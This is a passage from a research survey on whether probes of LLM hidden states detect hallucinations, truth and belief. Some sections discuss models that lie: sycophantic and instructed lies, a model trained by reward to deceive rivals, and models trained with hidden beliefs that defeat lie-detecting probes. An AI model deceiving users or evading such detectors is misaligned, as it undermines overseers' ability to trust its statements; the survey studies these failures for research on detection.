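*Grounding Probes* (2026) trains its probes on the hidden states of an "observer" model that reads text generated by other models. Because the observer did not write the text, the probes can't be detecting a trace of how the answer was produced. The paper also acknowledges that the same annotation rules govern RAGTruth's training and test sets, so a good test score could mean that a probe has learned the annotators' habits.

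In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave two models with 7 and 8 billion weights descriptions of cyberattack techniques and software flaws and asked for the official catalogue numbers. Their labelling rule was unusually lenient. A reply was an error only if it contained a number missing from the catalogue, so a real number for the wrong flaw was not an error. An equivalent rule for birthplaces would accept "Chicago" for Obama because Chicago is a real city. A detector given only the catalogue number, with no hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Qwen2.5-7B's replies. The same numbers could appear in training and test data, which would have made invented ones easy to recognise.

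The main purpose of the experiment was to measure what hidden states add to information that is available without them:

- gain = AUROC(visible signals + hidden states) − AUROC(visible signals)

The visible signals included the prompt, the reply, the probabilities of its tokens and the agreement among repeated replies. For catalogue numbers, the gain was 0.002 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 in Llama-3.1-8B, because the visible signals had left almost nothing to improve. On multiple-choice questions, where an error meant choosing the wrong option, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the visible signals included the full text of its response. So hidden states did contain extra information about errors, but much less than a probe's score on its own would suggest. (A probe can still be the cheaper choice, since it doesn't require repeated replies.)

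Labelling answers by the recall rule from the previous section would probably also raise a detector's score, because the detector would only have to separate unassociated hallucinations from everything else, which is the easier task.

### Which errors are in the test

A hallucination detector can work well on one kind of error and do worse than chance on another. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compared scores computed from the geometry of hidden states and attention. Two of the scores separated irrelevant replies from good ones with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96. On incoherent replies, their AUROCs were far below 0.5 because incoherent replies tended to get more reliable scores than good ones. A third score separated incoherent replies from good ones almost perfectly.

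Common misconceptions can also make a detector rate false answers as safer than true ones. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's methods samples ten replies and treats variation among their hidden states as a sign of error. It scored 0.82 on HaluBench but 0.27 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular myths. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the low score to models repeating confident myths with little variation. Such myths are probably similar to associated hallucinations, although the study does not classify errors that way.

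The source of the errors also matters. Belikova and Rykov distinguish natural errors, which a model makes in ordinary use, from errors that researchers provoke (for example, by withholding a document the model needs) and errors that researchers deliberately write or generate. Researchers can control the number of each type of deliberate error, but a detector may learn to recognize traces of the procedure that created them, which natural errors lack.

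### Probes that follow the model's own verdict

Even when trained on natural answers with accurate labels, a probe meant to detect correctness could instead detect the model's own judgement of its answer, because that judgement usually matches the facts. Lu (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, using answers that the model had misjudged.

Lu sampled eight answers to each question about mathematics or films from four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For each question with mixed results, Lu took one correct and one wrong answer and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model gave its preferred verdict a probability of at least 0.7 both times. This produces four groups:

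| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

A probe for correctness should score group B above group C. A probe for the model's verdict should do the opposite.

Lu recorded hidden states at the end of each answer, before asking for a verdict, and took the average difference between the states for correct and wrong answers as a correctness direction. For each of four models, Lu fitted this direction on mathematics and tested it on films, and vice versa. In all eight tests, the direction ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above correct answers that it rejected, even though Lu had fitted it using only correctness labels.

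To separate the two influences, Lu also calculated a direction for each, where the letters stand for the average hidden states of the groups:

- verdict direction = ½ [(A − B) + (C − D)]
- correctness direction = ½ [(A − C) + (B − D)]

The verdict direction carried over between mathematics and films in every model, but the separated correctness direction put groups B and C in the wrong order every time. Lu's results show that a probe can succeed in a new subject area by detecting the model's verdict, though some researchers take such success as a sign that the probe detects truth in general.

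Groups B and C contain only cases where the model confidently misjudged its own answer, and Lu does not estimate how common such cases are. In ordinary data, the model's verdict is usually right, so a probe that follows it will often be right too. The probe will fail when the model is confident in a wrong answer, which is likely the case for many associated hallucinations. Lu cites a related finding by Cheang and colleagues that apparent truth signals can reflect recall.

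A model's hidden states can contain its verdict on its own answer before it is asked to check that answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained a probe on hidden states from before the checking instruction to predict whether the model would approve its answer. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the later verdict and at 0.46 with actual correctness. The closer match with the verdict is expected, since the probe was trained on verdicts. But the result shows that a correctness probe trained at the same position would have had a strong verdict signal available to it.

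### What to report with a detector's score

These disagreements would be easier to resolve if researchers who publish a detector stated their labelling rule in full. Readers need to know who or what wrote the answers, whether the labels refer to the facts or to a source text, and how the graders treated hedged answers and refusals. If the detector marks the false words within an answer, readers also need to know how the researchers measured overlap with the annotators' marks. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation covers characters, words, names or sentences.

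The labels should come from the model under test, as Simhi and colleagues recommend. For labels based on paraphrases, Kim and colleagues advise sampling the answers with little or no randomness and publishing a graph that shows whether the labels have settled.

Kim and colleagues, like Cheang and colleagues, ask for separate results for each type of error. Researchers should also report the share of each type, so that readers who expect a different mix can recalculate the average. Simple baselines, such as the subject's page views or the text of the answer, would show how much of the score depends on the hidden states. For LLaMA-3-8B, a full report would give one probe's AUROC on associated and on unassociated hallucinations, the 16% share of associated ones, and the AUROC of 0.87 that page views achieve on the unassociated ones without access to the model.

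## Whether truth probes track truth

Researchers train truth probes on written statements that the model only reads, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", whereas they train most hallucination detectors on the model's own answers. If a truth probe can also tell true statements from false ones on new subjects, some researchers infer that the model represents truth in general. The weights of a linear probe form a "truth direction" in the space of hidden states, along which true and false statements separate.

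A model trained only to predict text could develop such a direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text with this pattern. It quickly memorised individual facts and then, much more slowly, learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions of later tokens. But in real text, a page that repeats one popular myth may well repeat others, so the same process could teach a model to separate reliable kinds of text from unreliable ones rather than true statements from false ones.

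### Training with and without labels

The supervised method needs statements that researchers have labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated this with LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, and added statements about capitals. Their probes were right 69% to 97% of the time, depending on the subject and the layer. These figures slightly overstate the probes' typical accuracy because they come from the best of ten probes for each test.

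Labels limit this method to statements that people can already check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes–no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be true, although the method never learns which. From each hidden state, the researchers subtract the average for all texts with the same ending, to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. A linear probe then converts the results into two probabilities of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

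- loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of them is 0, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show that a probe that is always right has the same loss as one that is always wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore reported the accuracy of the probe's answers or of their opposites, whichever was higher, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

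Across five older models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of UnifiedQA's prompt, the accuracy of the model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after). This suggested that a probe could recover the right answer while the model gave a wrong one. However, several of the datasets contained questions about whether a review was positive or what topic a text was about, which the model could answer from the prompt without recalling any facts.

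### What else satisfies the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes–no property of the questions meets the same condition. For example, if c is 1 for questions that mention a cat and 0 for the rest, a probe with p⁺ = c and p⁻ = 1 − c has a loss of exactly zero on every question and answers "Yes" whenever the question mentions a cat.

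The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and applied CCS to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. In a third, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. The probes in this version differed only in their random starting weights, and nearly half of them learned her opinion on the questions where her views mattered. Language models are trained on a great deal of text written from someone's point of view, so this confusion could easily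 arise outside an experiment.

### The negation objection

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods on negated statements. A probe that tracks truth should rate "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false after being trained on statements such as "The earth orbits the sun". The table shows the accuracy of their supervised probes at three layers of LLaMA 30B.

| Training data | Test data | Scientific facts | Companies |
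|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements on other subjects | Affirmative statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Affirmative statements on other subjects | Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Affirmative statements on all subjects, plus negated ones on one other subject | Negated statements | 53–60% | 57–63% |

CCS did no better, with an accuracy of 50% to 57% on pairs of affirmative and negated statements. At the last layer, the CCS probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. The probe was separating statements by whether they contained the word "not", which satisfies the CCS loss as well as separating them by truth does.

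Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that better training data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear to them, and in that data, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being both true and commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists. A probe that tracked one of these properties would pass every test drawn from the same data. Requiring logical consistency can't exclude them either, because the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't must also add up to 1.

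Later researchers explained much of the failure on negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found two relevant directions, a general truth direction and one whose meaning reverses when a statement is negated. In a simplified version, let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let n be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. A probe that gives the two directions weights a and b produces:

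- score = a·t + b·t·n

Suppose a probe gives weight a to a direction that tracks truth in all statements and weight b to one that reverses under negation. Its score is then (a + b)t for affirmative statements and (a − b)t for negated ones, where t is positive if the statement is true and negative if it is false. Training on affirmative statements alone can't show how to divide the weight, because their scores depend only on the sum of a and b. If a is 1 and b is 2, the probe scores affirmative statements correctly (3t) and negated ones backwards (−t), which would account for accuracies below 50%. Training on both kinds of statement separates the two directions, and the resulting classifier labeled about 94% of simple statements correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann had included negated statements in one test, but only 550 of them among about 16,000 affirmative ones, so getting them right would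 have done little to improve their probes' overall performance.

The result also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Transfer succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the version of that model trained to follow instructions. Success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. Still, the trend suggests that the 2023 failure was partly due to the weaker models available then.

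Bao and colleagues also repeated the basic test on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes relied on something the model had learned in training and did not compute the answers by themselves. They could still be tracking a property closely related to truth rather than truth itself.

### Two studies of transfer between tasks

If a model has a single truth direction, a probe should still work when the task changes. Two studies from June 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether probes do. One was *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

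| | Bao and colleagues | Azizian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Training data | Written statements, labelled true or false | The model's own answers to one task, labelled right or wrong |
| Test data | Exam questions, trivia, questions about a passage, and summaries | Six other tasks, including trivia, biology and mathematics |
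| Standard | Better than chance | As good as a probe trained on the test task |
| Conclusion | Probes transfer well | Probes mostly fail to transfer |

Bao and colleagues used one of their probes to filter Llama's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and filtering raised the share that were correct from 55.3% to 64.1%. These figures imply that it kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. So what the probe learned from plain statements was useful for trivia, but it still accepted most of the wrong answers.

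Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' weights as well as their scores. The cosine similarity between probes for different tasks was mostly below 0.5. When they forced each probe to use only a few of the numbers in a hidden state, most pairs of probes had less than 15% of those numbers in common. Training on six tasks didn't produce a probe that worked well on the seventh, and neither did a more complex, nonlinear design.

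The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions do. Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, and the largest similarity between probes (above 0.7) was for two of these sets. The clearest failures involved biology and mathematics. A mistake in arithmetic needn't involve a false belief about any fact, so there is little reason to expect a probe for such mistakes to resemble a probe for false statements. Probes trained on a model's own errors can also pick up whatever makes a task difficult, which is likely to differ between tasks.

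### Dependence on familiar wording

Both studies tested probes on data unlike their training data, so a poor score could be the fault of the probe or of the hidden states. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated these by altering the text and then training new probes on the altered versions. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, rearranged them in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each text was to the model by its perplexity:

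- perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)]

N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability per token.

On simple true and false statements in their original form, every method reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. As perplexity rose, the scores fell, and the pattern held across ten models and four datasets, though in one small Gemma model the decline was very slight. The drop was equally steep for exam questions that the model normally answered correctly. (Slopes of AUROC against perplexity range from −0.43 to −1.76 across the datasets, but they are hard to compare, because the paper gives both −1.76 and −0.53 for the same model and exam questions.)

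Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself fragile. The typo results support a weaker reading, since a typo in a subject's name may keep the model from retrieving a fact it has stored. The results for rearranged sentences are harder to explain this way, because the names are unchanged. Translation also lowered the scores sharply without raising perplexity, although some of the machine translations may have been wrong.

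Negation did not hurt the nonlinear probes' performance in this study. If a probe trained on negated statements can tell the true ones from the false ones, the model's hidden states must contain the necessary information. Haller and colleagues therefore attribute the 2023 failure to the trained probes, while Bao and colleagues attribute it to the models. Both could be right, since a weak model might separate true from false negated statements along a different direction from the one it uses for affirmative statements.

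### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth:

- **definitional**, such as the number of sides a triangle has
- **empirical**, such as the boiling point of water
- **logical**, such as what follows from two premises
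- **fictional**, such as who carried the ring to Mordor
- **ethical**, such as whether an action was wrong

There were 4,000 ethical examples and about 1,200 of each of the other four kinds. A linear probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

Ying and colleagues also built two tests of lying. In the first, a supposed expert states an answer to a science question, and the model sometimes abandons its earlier answer to agree, which they count as a sycophantic lie. In the second, the prompt contains an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, followed by true or false statements. They label the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods.

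Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on both tests. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest statements scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A score below 0.5 makes sense because the labels are reversed. The probe had learned to score false statements higher, and it partly kept doing so on ordinary text.

Chat training seems to make probes trained on ordinary truths worse at detecting sycophantic lies. These probes scored 0.74 on such lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

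A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists, even though training on one domain doesn't find it. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did nearly as well as specialised ones, while a probe did poorly on a task left out of its training. The joint probe's success is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a new kind of lie, and Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new kinds.

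The joint probe also can't be tracking literal truth, at least under the labels the paper describes, because it had to score true statements above false ones in most domains but below them when the model was pretending to be dishonest. A property closer to "appropriate in this context" would fit both cases.

The paper also helps to explain why comparing probes by ordinary cosine similarity can mislead. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the hidden states in the test data:

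- similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √[(uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv)]

Suppose hidden states contain just two numbers, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and two probes have weights u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3). The probes look almost opposite by ordinary cosine similarity, which is −0.8. But the second number varies so little that it barely affects either probe's score, and the similarity weighted by variance is 0.83. The weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. This close match is expected, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores. Still, the low cosine similarities that Azizian and colleagues found are weaker evidence of separate truth directions than they appear.

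Steering experiments gave less support for the general direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues pushed hidden states along several directions and compared the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one. Specialised directions shifted the difference by an average of 0.05 toward the right answer, while the general direction shifted it by 0.07 toward the wrong one. These shifts change the odds by about 5% and 7%, so neither had much influence on the model's answer.

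### When truth and the expected answer coincide

For four of the five kinds of truth, Ying and colleagues placed each statement after a request for a fact. A true statement was therefore always what the user had asked for, and a probe could have learned either property. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studied it in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1), and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. Four rows cover every case:

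| Who asks | Truth | Prescribed answer | Opposite of prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a probe to predict the truth using only ally trials, the "truth" and "prescribed answer" columns are identical, so a probe that learned either one will be right every time. Adding more ally trials can't show which one it learned. Training only on rival trials leaves a similar ambiguity, because there the truth always matches the opposite of the prescribed answer. Testing the probe on both kinds of trial can tell these possibilities apart, since a probe that follows the truth gets all four rows right, while one that follows the prescribed answer or its opposite gets two.

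The same reasoning ties the two possible scores together. On rival trials, each label is the reverse of the other, so for any probe:

- AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A truth probe that scores 0.1 on rival trials therefore scores 0.9 as a probe for the prescribed answer. The 0.1 does not prove that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward to play the game, until it gave rivals a false answer every time. A truth probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, in all three training runs. (The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.)

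An ordinary accuracy check can miss the problem. Jayabahu compared two truth probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B under different system prompts. Both were right on every held-out ally trial, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

In this game the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may only be reading a copy of it. To check, Jayabahu had an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe stayed at chance until after layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is good evidence that the probe can recover something the model has computed, but it doesn't show that the model used it. Pushing the reward-trained model along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

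### What "known to be false" would require

Calling a statement "known to be false" implies both that it is false and that the model knows it is false. Labels based on the facts test only the first claim. If a model accepts the false statement that Obama was born in Chicago, a probe that marks it as "known to be false" is wrong about the model but still scored as correct. To test the second claim, researchers need cases like Lu's, where the model's verdict disagrees with the facts.

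They also need test statements that separate truth from each property that usually accompanies it:

| What the probe might track instead | Test statements that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Truth in affirmative statements only | "Obama was not born in Chicago" |
| What most people believe | Popular myths, and true facts that few people know |
| Familiar wording | True statements in an unusual word order |
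| What the prompt asks for | True statements after an instruction to lie |
| The model's own verdict | False statements that the model accepts |

Passing these tests would rule out the listed alternatives, though there may be others. A probe that has passed none of them supports only the claim that the hidden state resembles the hidden states for statements researchers labelled false. A better-tested signal would still have to meet further conditions to count as a belief, including some about how the model uses it.

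The hardest cases are models that assert the opposite of what they believe. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. On 31 other models, which were only prompted to lie, all four detectors in the study worked better the more capable the model was. On the 13 trained models, the two probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, which read the written reasoning, remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to confirm the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

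## When an internal state counts as a belief

Even if a truth probe passes every test in the previous section, the model may not believe the statements the probe marks as true. This may depend partly on whether the model is recalling or guessing. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago by drawing on something it has stored about him, the answer may reflect a false belief. But if it guesses that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may have no belief about her birthplace, much as a person who calls "tails" needn't believe the coin will land that way.

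Recall isn't enough for belief, however, because the stored link between Obama and Chicago doesn't specify that he was born there. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish what a model stores in its weights from the representations that become active when it processes a prompt. The link is in the weights. A belief about Obama's birthplace would need something more specific, which concerns birth in particular and affects more than one answer. (Fierro and colleagues' definition, which is based on confidence, would settle the matter from a single question.)

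### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein, the two philosophers who tested truth probes on negated statements, later set out what such a probe should find. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they look for a mechanism inside the model that tags a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. They propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a different degree, and the better it does on all four, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

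Accuracy means that the decoded representation mostly matches the facts on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. One purpose of attributing beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. Researchers need to know the right answer to test accuracy, so they can use statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but not "humans have free will". A probe could score perfectly on settled questions without having found a belief, for example by tracking how easy a statement is to verify online.

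Coherence means that the representation respects logic and meaning. If the model rates "Paris is in France" as true, it should rate "Paris is not in France" as false. It should give "The cup is to the right of the dog" the same rating as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The representation should also cover combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Without this consistency, nobody could say what the model's view was. The test needs no labels, since researchers can check that a model treats "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and its negation as opposites without counting the stars. But a probe that tracked truth in some other, fully specified world would also pass, because truth in that world would be just as consistent.

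Uniformity means that the same decoding method works on every subject. A researcher might train a probe on cities and test it on plants. The representation would fail if true and false statements about plants separated along the same line as those about cities, but with the sides swapped. Herrmann and Levinstein call this criterion pragmatic. A model could track truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read its beliefs on subjects without labels. A representation could also be uniform without being a belief. For example, a signal for familiar wording might work equally well on cities, plants and numbers.

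Use means that the model draws on the representation when producing its output, in the way one would expect of a belief. Researchers usually test this by intervening on the representation. Suppose a model has to pick the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If a researcher pushes its representation of "75 is bigger than 50" toward falsity and the model then recommends the $75 one, it was probably using that representation. However, an effect on the output isn't enough to show that a representation is a belief. Changing a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should make it continue with "is" instead of "are", even though grammatical number isn't a belief.

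A model can also encode information without any sign that it uses it. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could decode how expert a model's audience was, but that steering along the same direction did not change the model's behaviour as predicted. The paper concludes that the model encodes this information without acting on it. Alternatively, the probe may have found a direction that merely correlates with the one the model uses.

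### Whether accuracy leaves room for false beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein require a representation to be accurate only on suitable test questions, so their accuracy criterion need not rule out the Obama case. They describe true beliefs as a "pragmatic starting point" and compare the task to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter first assumes that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and uses this to work out what the words mean. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this first assumption the Principle of Charity. The interpreter can then discover that the speaker is wrong about monetary policy. Similarly, researchers could identify a representation using facts that a model should get right, then use that representation to look for systematic errors.

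They considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, which would be a more lenient standard for a model with misleading training data. They rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and explains success less well. They acknowledge that the reasonableness standard might suit models trained on artificial data, whose beliefs could be almost entirely false.

The reply works only if the representation means the same thing for errors as for easy facts, and accuracy on easy facts can't show that it does. Lu's experiment on misjudged answers tests this more directly. The probes ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that it rejected. A probe for belief should do this, although it is a fault in an error detector.

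### One test of all four

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four criteria together. They trained linear probes on hidden states and on the outputs of single attention heads.

| Criterion | What they found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models distinguished true statements from false ones well |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across domains |
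| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour |

The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. One of these is minimal functionalism, which holds that a state is a belief because of the role it plays in a system.

The result on use is the most significant of the four, because Ying and colleagues had found that steering along a general truth direction barely affected Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The result on uniformity is weaker evidence, because a probe trained on many domains can still fail on a new one. Researchers measure accuracy against the facts, so a high score doesn't directly show which falsehoods a model believes.

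### How well a belief holds up beside other statements

The four criteria describe a belief at one moment. People also expect beliefs to survive most new information, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require this of models. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) propose a way to measure this stability. They trained probes to label statements "true", "false" or "neither". Statements in the "neither" class are about invented things, for example "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They say that the model believes a statement if the probe's most probable label for it is "true", disbelieves it if that label is "false", and suspends judgement if it is "neither".

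To measure the stability of a belief P, they pair it with every other statement x that the model does not disbelieve, and give the model "Given x, P". A second probe estimates the probability that this conditional is true. The stability of P is:

- γ(P) = (statements x for which "Given x, P" scores above t) / (all statements x)

The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the model believes. If P stayed above the threshold with 880 of 1,000 other statements, γ would be 0.88.

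Suppose a model gives equally strong support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable, though testing the two beliefs separately would not show this. Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, a belief's probability typically accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. Average stability was highest for beliefs about the locations of cities (a median of 0.88 across models) and lower for the meanings of words (0.74) and the uses of medicines (0.71).

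Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" fit together. In the logic they use, "Given x, P" is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same status as P. It follows that adding x can never make P more probable, and can make it less probable only by as much as the probability that x is false:

- Pr(P true) − Pr(x false) ≤ Pr("Given x, P" true) ≤ Pr(P true)

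For example, if P has a 0.90 probability of being true and x a 0.02 probability of being false, the conditional must score between 0.88 and 0.90. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs met all the conditions exactly. Such ranges are so narrow that small errors in the probes could explain many of the failures. The typical distance from the nearest coherent set of probabilities was small, at 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings. These departures still matter, because a slight change can move a conditional across the threshold and alter γ.

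The researchers tested whether stability affects behaviour by matching beliefs of equal probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each belief was true, then objected to its answer three times. The less stable beliefs changed more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations.

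Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief can be very stable. Their measure could therefore show how firmly a model believes that Obama was born in Chicago, provided that the probe classes the statement as a belief. The probe is trained with labels for truth, so the measure has the same problems as truth probes.

### Attributing belief from behaviour

On another approach, which doesn't require access to hidden states, a model has a belief if attributing that belief helps predict what the model will do. Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that the prediction must also work by treating the system as at least roughly rational, because a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything. Wilder takes this rationality requirement from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Without some such requirement, any behaviour would fit a sufficiently strange set of beliefs and desires.

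Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether the probabilities that models state are the ones they act on. They used four medical tasks involving heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. For 200 patients per task, they asked each model how likely the patient was to have the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They repeated everything five times with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning.

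If the stated probability is the model's real belief, it should contain everything the model has worked out about the patient. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in only one group. If that group turns out to be sicker, the decisions must have drawn on information that the stated probability left out. Some of this happened in all 16 combinations of task and model. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting patients' true condition by 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. (The interval for these smaller averages excluded zero only for GPT-5 at its high reasoning level.)

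A real belief should also move actions in a consistent direction. As the model's stated probability that the patient is ill rises, its decisions should shift toward choices that make more sense if the patient is ill. This clearly happened in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. In the other six, the data neither ruled out a consistent relationship nor firmly established one.

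Yamin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the model's preferences, stated probabilities and decisions can't be used to test anything beyond these two conditions. Meeting both shows only that the model acts like some roughly rational agent with that belief. A sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also meet them.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, don't take any one answer to be the belief. They infer the belief from many answers at once. Their three domains were screening for kidney disease, the game Werewolf (in which players try to work out who has a hidden role), and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per domain, they asked nine models 16 questions, of which three were about probability and 13 called for a decision. They then assumed that a single number z between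 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. For a decision to act or not, the model was:

- log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z), with b above 0

a and b depend on the question, while z depends on the case. Because b is positive, a stronger belief always makes action more likely. If the answers were unrelated, no value of z could predict them.

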